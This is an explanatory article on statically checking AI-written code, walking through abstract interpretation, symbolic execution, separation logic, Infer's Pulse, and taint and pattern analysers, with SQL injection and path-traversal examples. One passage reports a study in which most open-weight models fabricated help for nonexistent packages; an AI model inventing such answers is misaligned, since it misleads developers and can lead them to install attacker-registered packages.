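# Static analysis and automated verification of AI-written code in large software companies

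## What it means to check code without running it

Static analysis means examining a program's text to draw conclusions about its behaviour without running it. A tool that does this is called an analyser, and each problem it reports is an alert, which identifies a line of code and the rule it breaks. Compilers, which turn source code into something a machine can execute, have always done some static analysis, such as rejecting a call that passes text where a function needs a number. The analysers that large software companies run check for much more than compilers do. Companies use them alongside tests and human reviewers to examine new code before it reaches users.

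For most of their history, these tools examined code that people wrote. AI models now write much of it, often as coding agents, which write and edit code over many steps using tools such as compilers and test runners. How far automatic checks can replace a person reading that code depends on what the checks can establish.

### A function that passes its tests

*From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) uses the Java function below as a teaching example. The function returns the absolute value of a whole number.

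```java
static int abs(int i) {
    return (i < 0) ? -i : i;
}
```

A simple absolute-value function in Java returns minus `i` if `i` is below zero and returns `i` otherwise. Tests with 5, 0 and −5 exercise both paths through the function and pass, but the function returns a negative number when `i` is −2,147,483,648. A Java `int` has 32 bits and holds whole numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest number has no positive counterpart. Negating it overflows and produces −2,147,483,648 again. Programs often use an absolute value to pick a position in a table, and a negative position makes a Java program crash.

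Reading the paths exposes the defect without anyone having to guess which input triggers it. On the path where `i` is negative, `i` lies between −2,147,483,648 and −1, so `-i` must lie between 1 and 2,147,483,648. The top of that range is one more than an `int` can hold. This reasoning covers more than two billion inputs at once, and an analyser that tracks ranges of values can do it automatically.

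### What each technique gives as evidence

Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A failed test is very good evidence of an error because it supplies an input and a wrong output that anyone can reproduce, but a passed test is evidence about that input only. Møller and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Static Program Analysis*, repeat the old observation that testing may reveal errors but cannot show their absence. A computer could try all 4.3 billion inputs to `abs` in seconds, but a function of two such numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second.

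Fuzzing runs a program on a very large number of generated inputs to try to make it fail. It extends testing considerably but still checks only a sample of the possible inputs. A batch of a thousand inputs drawn uniformly at random has about a one in four million chance of including the bad one for `abs`, so generators often favour extreme values.

Static analysis is meant to reach conclusions that hold for every execution. Another of Vojdani's examples takes a number `x` between −10 and 10, doubles it if it is above 5, and otherwise replaces it with 9 − `x`. The program then divides 20 by `x`. Doubling leaves `x` between 12 and 20, and the other path leaves it between 4 and 19. The analyser Goblint therefore computes a range of 4 to 20 for `x` at the division and reports that the program never divides by zero. The range is a witness, meaning evidence that a person or a second tool can check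 against the code.

Formal verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and proves mathematically that the program meets it. A proof checker, a small program that confirms each step, then accepts or rejects the proof. Vojdani wrote an absolute-value function in Dafny, a language with built-in support for proofs, and proved that its result is never below zero. When the proved version was compared with a Java version on 1,000 inputs, the two disagreed only at −2,147,483,648. Java's integers have an upper limit and Dafny's don't, so the proof was correct for the Dafny model but didn't cover the overflow in Java. Much of the work in verification is building a model and a specification that match the real program closely enough for the proof to be useful.

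### Why every analyser gives something up

An analyser can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alert about something that cannot go wrong. If the input to the division example lies between 0 and 10 instead, the two paths leave `x` either between 4 and 9 or between 12 and 20. An analyser that stores only one range per variable merges these into 4 to 20, so it raises an alert if the program divides by `x` − 10, even though `x` is never 10. A false negative is a real defect that the analyser does not report.

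An analysis is sound if, under its stated assumptions, it misses no defect of the kind it covers. The word is also used in the opposite sense. In logic, a sound system proves only true statements, so if the statement is "this program has a bug", a sound analysis raises no false alarms but may miss bugs. Kalhauge's *Introduction*, the opening notes of a university course on program analysis, gives the logical definition and observes that people who build and use bug-finding tools often call an analysis sound when it has no false negatives.

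Better engineering cannot remove both kinds of mistake for all programs, because no checker can always tell whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a checker, `does_halt`, could. Kalhauge builds a program around it with one loop, which prints a word and repeats as long as `does_halt` returns "stops" for the program itself. The program then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops at once if the answer is "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

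The same difficulty applies to other questions about behaviour. Adding a line that divides by zero to the end of a program that otherwise never does so produces a program that divides by zero exactly when the original finishes. A perfect detector of division by zero would therefore also be a perfect detector of stopping. Rice (1953) proved the general result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. In terms of programs, Rice's theorem covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, and no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover questions about the text alone, such as whether a file contains the word `eval`, which a tool can easily check. Rice also remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions. The range argument about `abs` is one of them.

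A tool builder can over-approximate, so that the tool considers every behaviour the program might have and some that it cannot, which leads to false positives. The builder can instead under-approximate, so that the tool considers only some of the program's possible behaviours, which leads to false negatives. A third option is to ask people to supply annotations or proofs, so that the tool has the easier job of checking them.

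Most practical tools mix these. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by researchers in the field, reported that its authors knew of no realistic whole-program analyser that did not deliberately make unsound choices. For example, JavaScript's `eval` executes text as code. A strictly sound analyser would have to assume that `eval` might do anything, and would then have to consider so many impossible behaviours that its conclusions would be useless. Analysers commonly treat the call as if it did nothing, unless they can work out the text in advance. Few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval`. A clean result therefore holds only for the language features the tool models, and anyone relying on it needs to know which ones those are.

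### Five kinds of defect

Defects differ in what a checker must know in order to find them, and by that measure they fall into five kinds.

*Memory and null errors* break the rules of the programming language. They occur when a program writes past the end of a block of memory, uses memory it has already released, or follows a null reference, which points to nothing. A checker can look for them without knowing what the program is for. In the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, a yearly ranking by the American non-profit MITRE, out-of-bounds writes rank fifth, use of released memory seventh and null dereferences thirteenth.

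*Data races* occur when two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. If two threads each add one to a counter that holds 7, both may read 7 and write 8, so one addition is lost. The result depends on timing, so code can pass a test a thousand times and still fail in production. *CONCUR* (2026), a benchmark for concurrent code written by language models, found that the most frequent concurrency errors in the models' programs were race conditions and deadlocks, in which threads wait for one another forever.

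*Untrusted data reaching dangerous operations* causes the top two weaknesses on MITRE's list, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. In SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command, so an attacker can type text that the database runs as part of the command. To find these flaws, a checker needs information about where outside data enters the program, which operations are dangerous, and what makes the data safe in between.

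*Calls to things that do not exist* are a form of hallucination, in which a model invents functions, libraries or behaviours. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) singled out hallucination as particularly relevant to AI, but found that most categories of bug in AI-generated code also occur in human-written code. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave impossible requests to 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. One request asked for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a JavaScript package that has never existed, and 16 of the 17 models went along with it. Across requests for plausible but nonexistent packages and features, models with up to 7 billion parameters fabricated an answer 88% of the time, and those with at least 80 billion did so 61% of the time. Because the prompts supplied the false names, these rates measure how often models fail to object,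 and are weak evidence of how often they invent names unprompted. Checking the public package registry exposes an invented name, but only until an attacker registers a malicious package under that name.

*Logic and authorisation errors* are the hardest for a machine to find, because the code can be well-formed and still do the wrong thing. A function that fetches an invoice by its number without checking whether it belongs to the person asking contains no illegal operation. Only somebody who knows the intended rule can tell that the check is missing. MITRE ranks missing authorisation fourth, up from ninth a year earlier, and incorrect authorisation seventeenth.

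These five kinds are a coarse classification. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) derived 87 types of problem from 20 interviews, 299 shared conversations with ChatGPT, and 914 candidate code changes whose descriptions seemed to blame an AI tool for a fault. Some of their types, such as nonexistent functions, fit the five kinds directly, while others concern quality more broadly. In the conversations, they also found problems that static analysers cannot detect, such as tests written with the wrong expected answer. Because they searched for cases in which developers had noticed a problem and blamed the AI, their catalogue is better evidence of how varied the problems are than of how often they occur.

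### From an author's change to running software

Large companies keep their code in shared codebases, which developers change by submitting proposed changes for review. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls a proposed change a diff, and many other companies call it a pull request. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process at Meta. The developer writes the change, explains it, adds a plan for testing it, and asks one or more colleagues to review it. Automated systems build the software and run its tests, and analysers such as Meta's Infer post alerts in the same tool where reviewers write their comments. The developer revises the diff until a reviewer accepts it, or else abandons it.

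An accepted diff lands, meaning it merges into the shared codebase. Meta then releases the new code in stages, starting with a small part of its systems, while engineers watch logs and other measurements for trouble. If something breaks, they can roll back the release, and a developer can revert the diff, undoing it in the codebase, though a revert cannot undo a disclosure of private data. A compiler, a test, an analyser, a reviewer or a monitoring system can catch a defect, and fixing it generally takes less work the earlier it is caught.

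Code review does more than find defects. Adams and colleagues note that authors write more carefully when they expect a colleague to read their code, that reviewers suggest better designs, and that engineers at Meta rely on review to coordinate their work across a very large codebase. All of this takes limited human attention, and AI has increased the amount of code that needs review.

Adams and colleagues report that over one year, significant lines per human-landed diff at Meta rose by 105.9%, and diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. They attribute over 80% of the growth to agentic AI. If both figures cover roughly the same changes, each developer now sends about three times as many lines into review as a year earlier. The attribution to agents is less certain than the totals because people also use AI in diffs that count as their own.

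Reviewers at Meta have fallen behind. Adams and colleagues report that the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours is falling, though they do not publish the share itself, and they found thousands of diffs waiting in some large groups. They concluded that having people read most diffs does not scale. Meta now lets a system called RADAR approve and land some low-risk changes that no person has read.

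## How an analyser reasons about every path through a program

An analyser works with descriptions that each cover many possible runs of a program, such as a range of numbers or a formula about the contents of memory, because it cannot follow the runs one at a time. The kind of description determines which defects a tool can find and which false positives it raises. Infer, the analyser that Meta runs on its developers' diffs, has used several kinds over the years, and its engineers have changed their minds about what an alert should mean.

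### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977. It runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on the values themselves. The descriptions available to a tool make up its abstract domain. One of the simplest is the interval domain, in which the tool stores only the lowest and highest values that each numeric variable might have. Every operation needs a version that works on intervals. For example, adding 1 to [0, 4] gives [1, 5].

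The C code below fills an array of ten elements with zeros. Array positions in C start at 0, so the valid positions here run from 0 to 9.

```c
int a[10];
int i = 0;
while (i < 10) {
    a[i] = 0;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The analysis starts with `i` in [0, 0]. The loop's condition, or guard, holds for 0, so the tool goes through the body, checks that position 0 exists, and adds 1 to get [1, 1]. The program can now be at the top of the loop with `i` at 0, if it has just arrived, or at 1, if it has gone round once. The tool joins the two intervals by taking the smallest interval that contains both, [0, 1]. The next pass gives [0, 2], and the one after that [0, 3].

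This process would settle after about ten trips here, but a loop that counts to a million would need a million, and one that counts to an unknown limit might never settle. Widening shortens the process by replacing any bound that is still changing from one trip to the next with infinity, so [0, 0] followed by [0, 1] becomes [0, ∞). This range is far too wide, but the loop's guard requires `i` to be below 10, which narrows it to [0, 9] inside the loop, so every write to `a[i]` lands inside the array. Adding 1 gives [1, 10], and joining that with the initial [0, 0] gives [0, 10]. Since [0, ∞) already contains this range, further trips cannot add anything, and the analysis stops after working through the body twice, having covered every trip round the loop.

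Suppose the programmer had written `<=` instead of `<`, which is an easy slip to make.

| | `i < 10` | `i <= 10` |
|---|---|---|
| `i` at the top of the loop, after widening | [0, ∞) | [0, ∞) |
| `i` in the body, after the guard | [0, 9] | [0, 10] |
| Valid positions in `a` | [0, 9] | [0, 9] |
| Result | no alert | alert: `i` may be 10 |

The alert is correct. On the eleventh pass through the loop, the program writes to `a[10]`, just past the end of the array, and may overwrite whatever is stored there.

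The same arithmetic can also raise a false alarm. Suppose `x` lies between 0 and 9 and a program computes `100 / (x - x + 1)`. The divisor is always 1, but the tool stores only the range of each operand, not the fact that both are the same number. It therefore calculates that `x - x` can run from 0 − 9 to 9 − 0. Adding 1 gives [−8, 10], which contains 0, so the tool warns of a division by zero. Few people would write `x - x`, but the same loss of information occurs whenever two quantities depend on each other, such as a position in a buffer and the buffer's length.

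Relational domains keep some of these connections. The octagon domain stores bounds on the sums and differences of pairs of variables, so if a program copies `x` into `y`, the tool can record that `x - y` is 0. This makes the analysis slower, because the work of keeping all the pairs consistent grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables.

Abstract interpretation has produced some of the field's strongest guarantees. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues (2011), in *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction*, cite the analyser Astrée, which proved that Airbus code contained no run-time errors. They note that Astrée worked only on programs that do not allocate memory while running, and most ordinary software allocates it constantly.

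### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution runs a program with a symbol in place of each input and keeps every path separate. As it follows a path, the tool collects a path condition, which is the set of constraints the inputs must meet for the program to take that path.

In Vojdani's division example, the program doubles `x` if it is above 5, otherwise replaces it with 9 − `x`, and then divides by `x` − 10. The original input, X, is between 0 and 10. On the doubling path, the path condition is 5 < X ≤ 10 and the divisor is 2X − 10, which is 0 only if X is 5. On the subtracting path, the condition is 0 ≤ X ≤ 5 and the divisor is −1 − X, which is 0 only if X is −1. Neither value satisfies the condition for its path, so the program never divides by zero. Checking each path separately therefore avoids the false positive that interval analysis produces.

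A tool passes such questions to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints or shows that none exist. If the input can be as low as −10, the solver finds −1 for the subtracting path. The program crashes when run on −1, so the alert comes with a test that anyone can repeat.

The difficulty is the number of paths. Each `if` can double it, so twenty independent ones in a row give 1,048,576 paths, and 266 give more than 10⁸⁰, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. When Facebook (now Meta) released Infer's source code, it said that the possibilities in a large application outnumber those atoms. A loop that runs `n` times also has a separate path for every possible value of `n`. Solvers can also run out of time on a single path if its constraints are hard, for example if they multiply many unknowns together.

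One remedy is to store what the tool has learned about each function and reuse it. *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier symbolic execution tools that did this. They handled device drivers of up to just over 30,000 lines, with running times in the hundreds of minutes, whereas an analyser that comments on diffs has to handle millions of lines in minutes. Microsoft later built storing and reusing results into tools it used in production, but did not switch the feature on widely by default, because other techniques coped better with the number of paths.

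### Separation logic

Storing results for each function is harder than it sounds, because functions share memory. Consider two lines of C that write through pointers, which are variables holding memory addresses:

```c
*x = 3;
*y = 5;
```

The cell at address `x` now holds 3 if `x` and `y` are different addresses, and 5 if they are the same. Twenty pointers form 190 pairs, and the two pointers in any pair might hold the same address. An analyser that cannot rule this out has to treat every write as possibly changing almost anything.

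Separation logic has notation for saying that parts of memory do not overlap. The formula `x ↦ 3` describes a piece of memory with exactly one cell, at address `x`, containing 3. The separating conjunction `P * Q`, read "`P` and separately `Q`", holds if the memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying `P` and the other satisfying `Q`. So `x ↦ 3 * y ↦ 5` implies that `x` and `y` are different addresses. In ordinary logic, stating a fact twice adds nothing, but `x ↦ 3 * x ↦ 3` is always false, because a single cell cannot be in both parts.

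Specifications in this logic take the form `{P} C {Q}`, called a Hoare triple. If the precondition `P` holds before the code `C` runs, then the postcondition `Q` holds when it finishes. Infer's *Separation logic and bi-abduction*, a page of the tool's documentation, uses the example of a function that closes a resource, such as a file. One can write its specification as:

```text
{r ↦ open}  close(r)  {r ↦ closed}
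```

The triple mentions only the memory that `close` uses, called its footprint. The frame rule extends it to larger memories. From `{P} C {Q}` one may infer `{P * R} C {Q * R}` for any `R`, as long as `C` does not assign to a variable that `R` mentions. If a program has two open resources and closes one, the rule gives:

```text
{r1 ↦ open * r2 ↦ open}  close(r1)  {r1 ↦ closed * r2 ↦ open}
```

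The frame rule lets a tool analyse a function once, on its own, and use the result wherever other code calls it. Without the rule, the specification of `close` would have to list everything else in memory and state that it stays the same.

### Bi-abduction

Somebody still has to supply the preconditions. Calcagno and colleagues had previously built a separation logic tool that needed them written by hand, and recall studying a program for days or weeks before they could start the analysis. Bi-abduction automates that step. Suppose `A` describes the memory that the tool has established at some point in a function, and `B` describes what the next call requires. The tool looks for two more formulas, `M` and `F`, such that

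```text
A * M  ⊢  B * F
```

where `⊢` means that the left side entails the right. `M`, the anti-frame, is the memory that the call needs and `A` lacks. `F`, the frame, is the memory that `A` describes and the call leaves alone. The name comes from abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for inferring a hypothesis that would explain something.

Take a function with no specification whose body is `close(r1); close(r2);`. The tool begins with `emp`, the description of an empty memory.

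| Call | `A`, established | `B`, required | `M`, missing | `F`, left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `close(r1)` | `emp` | `r1 ↦ open` | `r1 ↦ open` | `emp` |
| `close(r2)` | `r1 ↦ closed` | `r2 ↦ open` | `r2 ↦ open` | `r1 ↦ closed` |

The tool moves everything missing to the start of the function, where it becomes the precondition `r1 ↦ open * r2 ↦ open`. The tool infers both this and the postcondition, `r1 ↦ closed * r2 ↦ closed`, without anyone writing them. The precondition also rules out passing the same resource twice, even though nothing in the body mentions that mistake. The separating conjunction cannot hold for such a call, so the tool can flag it.

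The equation has many solutions, and some are useless. A contradiction entails anything, so `M` has to be consistent with `A`. Calcagno and colleagues use heuristics to choose an `M` close to the function's footprint. No algorithm can compute that footprint exactly in every case.

 

Analysing loops requires something like widening. A function that frees a linked list, in which each cell holds the address of the next, needs one allocated cell for the first pass through its loop, two for the second and so on, so the precondition would grow forever. Calcagno and colleagues replace two linked cells with a list segment of unspecified length, so that further passes add nothing to the precondition. This generalisation is a guess, because code that is safe on two cells might fail on five. Their tool, Abductor, therefore analyses the function again from the guessed precondition and discards that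 precondition if the check fails. They ran Abductor on several open-source projects, one of them over three million lines long. It needed no manual preparation, though it proved nothing about some functions.

### Function summaries and the OpenSSL alert

A function summary is the set of precondition and postcondition pairs that a tool finds for a function. Summaries make interprocedural analysis, which follows behaviour across several functions or files, practical on large codebases. The tool analyses a function before the functions that call it, and at each call it uses the summary instead of analysing the body again.

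Engineers at Facebook explained the method with an alert that Infer raised on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The code calls a function that produces a time value and then reads a field of the result:

```c
revtm = X509_gmtime_adj(NULL, 0);

i = revtm->length + 1;
```

Nothing in these lines looks wrong. The problem begins in another file, and the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A function further down the chain of calls, `ASN1_TIME_adj`, asks `OPENSSL_gmtime` to convert a time. If the answer is null, `ASN1_TIME_adj` also returns null. Its summary therefore has two outcomes, `return = null` and `return ↦ –`, where the dash stands for any contents.
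2. The functions in between pass the result upwards, so the summary of `X509_gmtime_adj` includes null as well.
3. After the call, the tool considers both cases for `revtm`. Reading `revtm->length` requires `revtm ↦ –`, which holds if the function returned a valid address.
4. If `revtm` is null, no consistent `M` can supply the missing cell, because null is never the address of one. The function has only just assigned `revtm`, so a stricter precondition would not help either. The proof fails, and Infer raises an alert.

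The full trace has 61 steps and passes through eight functions in six files. The Clang Static Analyzer did not find the problem. As far as the engineers knew, it did not reason across files. An OpenSSL developer fixed the problem by adding a check that returns early if `revtm` is null. At Facebook, most of the Java null errors in a sample of fixed Infer alerts also involved more than one function.

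The engineers used the same fix to measure the benefit of stored summaries. OpenSSL had over 300,000 lines in about 700 files. Translating it into Infer's internal language took five minutes, and analysing it on one processor took another 22. After the fix, Infer translated and analysed only the changed file, in 41 seconds, or about a fortieth of the time. If a changed function gets a new summary, Infer must also reanalyse its callers, but results for unrelated code remain valid. Reusing those results lets an analyser comment on a diff while the developer is still working on it.

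The engineers spent hours on the OpenSSL alert and could not decide whether the null could occur. Infer had raised the alert because it failed to prove that the code was safe, not because it had traced a route from the program's starting point to the error. They took some reassurance from other places in OpenSSL that do check the result of `OPENSSL_gmtime` for null. They concluded that no one can measure a false positive rate on a large, changing codebase, and preferred to count how many alerts developers fix.

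### Incorrectness logic and Pulse

A failed proof is weak evidence of a bug, since the tool's descriptions may have been too coarse for the proof to succeed. Le and colleagues point out that the original Infer reported bugs using a logic for proving their absence. Infer's team used heuristics to decide which failed proofs to report, and refined them using developers' reactions.

Peter O'Hearn, one of Infer's creators, published incorrectness logic in 2020 to give bug-finding its own foundation. In their lectures on the subject, Bruni and Gori (2024) quote his observation that programmers may spend most of their time reasoning about incorrectness, even if they would like correctness. The logic reverses the Hoare triple. In `{P} C {Q}`, `Q` must include every state in which the code can finish when it starts from `P`. In an incorrectness triple, `[P] C [Q]`, every state in `Q` must be reachable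 by some run starting from `P`.

Suppose a function returns the square of a whole number, ignoring overflow. "The result is at least 0" is a valid Hoare postcondition because it covers every result. It is not valid in incorrectness logic because it also allows 3, which no input produces. "The result is 4 or 9" is valid in incorrectness logic because some input produces each number, but it is not a valid Hoare postcondition because it omits other results, such as 16.

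To prove that a program is safe, a tool must account for every path. A tool that only has to show that errors are reachable can follow a loop for a few iterations and drop paths when it runs short of time, and its findings on the other paths will still be valid. Its results don't cover the paths it dropped, so the absence of an alert doesn't prove the absence of a bug.

An error can be reachable and still not deserve an alert. Le and colleagues give the example of a function that writes 10 to the address it receives. The function crashes if that address is null, but this is seldom worth reporting because its author presumably expects callers to pass a valid address. They call such an error latent because it depends on the caller. An error is manifest if the function can reach the error from every possible starting state. Their tool, Pulse-X, reports null errors only when they are manifest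 or occur in the program's main function. It keeps latent errors in the function's summary, so if another function always passes null, the error becomes manifest in that caller and Pulse-X reports it.

Le and colleagues proved that if a function in a complete program has a manifest error, either the program never calls that function or some run from the start of the program reaches an error. The theorem holds for their mathematical model of programs, and the tool still raised false positives where real code departed from that model.

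Le and colleagues also tried Pulse-X on OpenSSL. On a version from around 2015, it found 306 possible errors and reported 26, of which developers had since fixed 19. On a newer version it reported 30, and they judged 15 of them real, 10 likely false and 5 uncertain. OpenSSL's maintainers eventually accepted all 15. They had at first rejected one because `app_malloc`, the function that allocates the memory, stops the program if allocation fails. But Pulse-X's trace led to a second `app_malloc`, in a test file, which returned null instead. The maintainers then changed that function to stop the program too.

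Meta built a slightly looser version of this reporting rule into Pulse, the engine that now does most of Infer's work on memory errors. According to Le and colleagues, this version cut false positives enough for Meta to turn on null checks in production for codebases with millions of lines. Infer's documentation page *Pulse* illustrates the rule in Java. Pulse reports an error when a method creates a new `Person`, whose emergency contact is null by default, and reads that contact's address. If the method instead receives the `Person` from its caller, Pulse reports nothing unless it finds a call that shows the error can definitely happen.

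Pulse does not follow incorrectness logic strictly. *InfERL* (Hajdu, Marescotti and colleagues, 2022), which presents an extension of Infer to the Erlang code behind WhatsApp, describes Pulse as generally under-approximating, with exceptions for practical reasons. Pulse limits the size of each summary and how many times it goes through a loop. Infer once reanalysed functions that call themselves until their summaries stopped changing, but experiments showed that computing each summary at most once was faster and just as useful to developers.

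Infer 1.3.0 removed the original bi-abduction checker in favour of Pulse, which still uses bi-abduction to work out what a function needs. The release also adds an option for Pulse to join states by over-approximation, so one engine may eventually combine over-approximation and under-approximation. In *Non-termination Proving at Scale*, Raad, Vanegue and O'Hearn (2024) used under-approximation to extend Pulse to prove that particular pieces of code can run forever, although no checker can decide this for every program. They found several previously unknown bugs of this kind in large libraries.

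### Assumptions and lost precision

Interval analysis covers every run only if its arithmetic matches the machine's, including overflow. Its precision can depend on small details in the code. The array loop would be just as safe with the guard `i != 10`, but removing 10 from [0, ∞) leaves a gap, which an interval cannot represent. The tool therefore keeps [0, ∞) and raises a false alert. A common fix is to widen first to constants that appear in the program, which gives [0, 10]. The guard then removes 10, leaving [0, 9].

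Symbolic execution relies on the solver's numbers behaving like the program's. Le and colleagues acknowledge that Pulse-X uses a solver for fractions instead of fixed-size integers. It accepts 2x = 1 because x can be one half, so code that runs only under that condition appears reachable even though no whole number satisfies it. The solver's numbers also have no upper limit, so it cannot expose the overflow in `abs`.

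Limits on the number of paths an analyser explores cause false negatives even when its logic is right. In the older OpenSSL, a function could write to memory that the program had failed to allocate. Pulse-X found the error but classed it as latent. The main function called this function in a way that made the error manifest, but the call came after 20 conditional statements and two loops, and Pulse-X reached its path limit before it got to that call. The original Infer had reported the bug years earlier.

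Separation logic needs formulas for a program's data structures. Calcagno and colleagues expect any fixed collection of formulas to fail somewhere in a program as large as Linux. When a whole-program analysis fails this way, its results are useless from that point on. An analysis built from summaries loses precision in the functions it cannot describe but can still give precise results for others.

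All these methods work less well when some of the code is unavailable for analysis, such as a library supplied only in compiled form. Pulse treats an unknown function as one that may have changed any memory it can reach through its arguments. If a program allocates memory and passes it to such a function, Pulse treats the memory as possibly freed, and so misses a leak if it was not. If the function always stores 5 in a variable, Pulse cannot use that fact, and may report an error in code that runs only when the variable holds something else. Ignoring alerts that involved unknown code would have removed every false positive Le and colleagues saw in OpenSSL, but also 5 of the 15 real bugs.

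The methods as described here also follow one thread at a time. Infer uses a separate analysis to look for data races. Its summaries record which memory a function accesses and which locks it holds. Erlang programs consist of processes that exchange messages, and Hajdu and colleagues analysed them by treating sending a message as having no effect and receiving one as producing an arbitrary value.

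Every alert in this section concerns a rule that applies to all programs, such as never reading through a null pointer. A summary can also record that a function returns text typed by a visitor. Taint analysis is based on such records, but it requires someone to specify which inputs are untrusted and which operations are dangerous.

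## Following untrusted data and matching known bad patterns

Most security scanning uses one of two methods, and both depend on knowledge people write down in advance. Pattern rules search code for constructions that are often dangerous. Taint analysis tracks data from untrusted inputs, called sources, to dangerous operations, called sinks. Pattern rules need much less computation, but they don't establish whether an attacker controls the data in the code they match.

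### Rules over the syntax tree

A parser turns a program's text into a syntax tree, which records how the parts fit together. An assignment, for example, becomes a node with a variable on one side and an expression on the other. A pattern rule describes a shape to look for in this tree, so it can match code even when comments or line breaks would cause a plain text search to miss it.

Bandit, an open-source analyser for Python, has a rule for SQL injection. According to its documentation page, *B608*, the rule looks for strings that resemble SQL commands and are part of a string-building operation. The two lines below build the same string, but only the first matches.

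```python
query = f"INSERT INTO students VALUES ('{name}')"
query = "".join(["INSERT INTO students VALUES ('", name, "')"])
```

Both are dangerous if `name` comes from a web form. The Open Source Security Foundation's *CWE-89* gives the example of a student called `Robert'); DROP TABLE students;--`. The quotation mark and bracket end the insertion early. If the program's database call accepts several commands at once, the database then deletes the `students` table.

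Ruff, another Python checker, has its own version of the rule. *Implement bandit's 'hardcoded-sql-expressions' S608* lists the forms it inspects, which are strings built with `+`, `%`, `.format` or an f-string. The first line above uses one of these forms, but the SQL text in the second line is an item in a list, which the rule doesn't inspect. Someone could add a case for `join`, but a programmer can also extend a string with `+=` or build it in a helper function.

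The rule also matches harmless code, such as `f"SELECT name FROM {table}"` when `table` is a constant that the programmer chose. Bandit gives a match low confidence, or medium if the string is inside a call to `execute` or `executemany`, which send commands to a database.

Semgrep, an analyser that supports many languages, lets people write rules that look like the code they search for. Semgrep's *pattern syntax* gives the example `requests.get(..., verify=False, ...)`, where each `...` stands for any number of arguments. The pattern finds calls that fetch a web address without checking the site's security certificate. Semgrep also recognises some code that is written differently but means the same, such as a function imported under another name or a constant stored in a variable. The pattern still misses this version:

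```python
session = requests.Session()
session.verify = False
session.get(url)
```

There is no call to `requests.get` here, so the rule would need a second pattern. The `...` operator also cannot skip from inside a block to the code after it, so a pattern for `foo()` followed by `bar()` does not match if `foo()` is inside an `if` and `bar()` comes afterwards.

A complaint about CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, shows how pattern matching differs from following data. In GitHub's *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a user who had also run Bandit's SQL rule asked why CodeQL did not flag the same code. The reply was that the code only created and returned a string, whereas CodeQL flags SQL injection only when it finds untrusted data flowing into a database call.

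### One SQL injection through three functions

The Python code below condenses an example from Facebook's *Pysa*, which describes the company's taint analyser for Python. The three functions would normally be in different files.

```python
def get_profile(request):
    return load_profile(request.GET["user_id"])

def load_profile(user_id):
    user = load_user(user_id)
    return user, load_pictures(user.id)

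def load_pictures(owner):
    query = f"SELECT * FROM pictures WHERE user_id = {owner}"
    return connection.execute(query)
```

`load_pictures` pastes its argument into a database command, but nobody can exploit this yet because `load_user` looks the visitor up safely and `load_pictures` receives the number stored in the database. Then an engineer changes the code to fetch the user and the pictures at the same time, to save a little time. The user's record isn't available yet when `load_pictures` is called, so the engineer replaces `user.id` with `user_id`, the value the visitor sent. A visitor who sends `0 OR 1=1` as a user number now makes the database select everyone's pictures.

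In taint analysis, a function summary records which parameters eventually reach a sink and whether the function returns data from a source. It must also record whether tainted data can pass from a parameter to the return value. Here the source is `request.GET` and the sink is the command passed to `execute`.

| Function | Summary before the change | Summary after the change |
|---|---|---|
| `load_pictures` | `owner` reaches an SQL sink | `owner` reaches an SQL sink |
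| `load_profile` | no parameter reaches a sink | `user_id` reaches an SQL sink, through `load_pictures` |
| `get_profile` | passes source data to `load_profile`: no alert | passes source data to `load_profile`: alert |

Whether the tool flags the original code depends on its summary of `load_user`. If the tool assumed that the function's return value is as untrusted as its argument, it would raise a false positive. Facebook says only that a correctly configured Pysa would probably not flag that code.

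Bandit's rule matches the f-string in `load_pictures` both before and after the change, so it does not show the engineer that this diff made the flaw exploitable. The taint analysis raises an alert when the diff connects untrusted data to that line, even though the diff does not change the line itself. The usual fix is to send the command and the value separately, as in `execute("SELECT * FROM pictures WHERE user_id = ?", [owner])`. The database then treats `owner` only as a value, so the taint rule needs to list only the first argument of `execute` as a sink.

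### How Zoncolan and CodeQL find flows

Zoncolan is Meta's taint analyser for Hack, the language of Facebook's web code. Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019), which introduced the tool publicly, explains that it builds a graph of which functions call which and summarises each function separately. This is a form of abstract interpretation in which the abstract values record where data came from and where it may go, instead of ranges of numbers. This keeps the summaries small. Zoncolan can analyse independent functions in parallel, and it reanalyses functions that call each other until it finds no new flows.

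One of Zoncolan's rules began with a report from an outside security researcher. A page for adding people to a group built the address of a web form by joining a fixed beginning to a username from the request. The form included a secret token that Facebook's servers used to check that a request was genuine. If the username was `../../users/delete_user/`, the address led to the page for deleting an account, and submitting the form sent that page a valid token. Zoncolan treats the form's address as a sink. Its summary of the function that creates the form records that the username reaches this sink, and its summary of the calling function records that the username comes from the request. Zoncolan combines the two summaries to produce the alert.

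Before CodeQL searches code, a program called an extractor converts the source files into a database, according to GitHub's *CodeQL documentation*. For Java, one table has a row for every expression and another has a row for every statement. The database also holds the syntax tree, a graph of the order in which statements can run, and a graph of how data moves between them. For compiled languages, the extractor monitors the normal build and copies each file the compiler processes.

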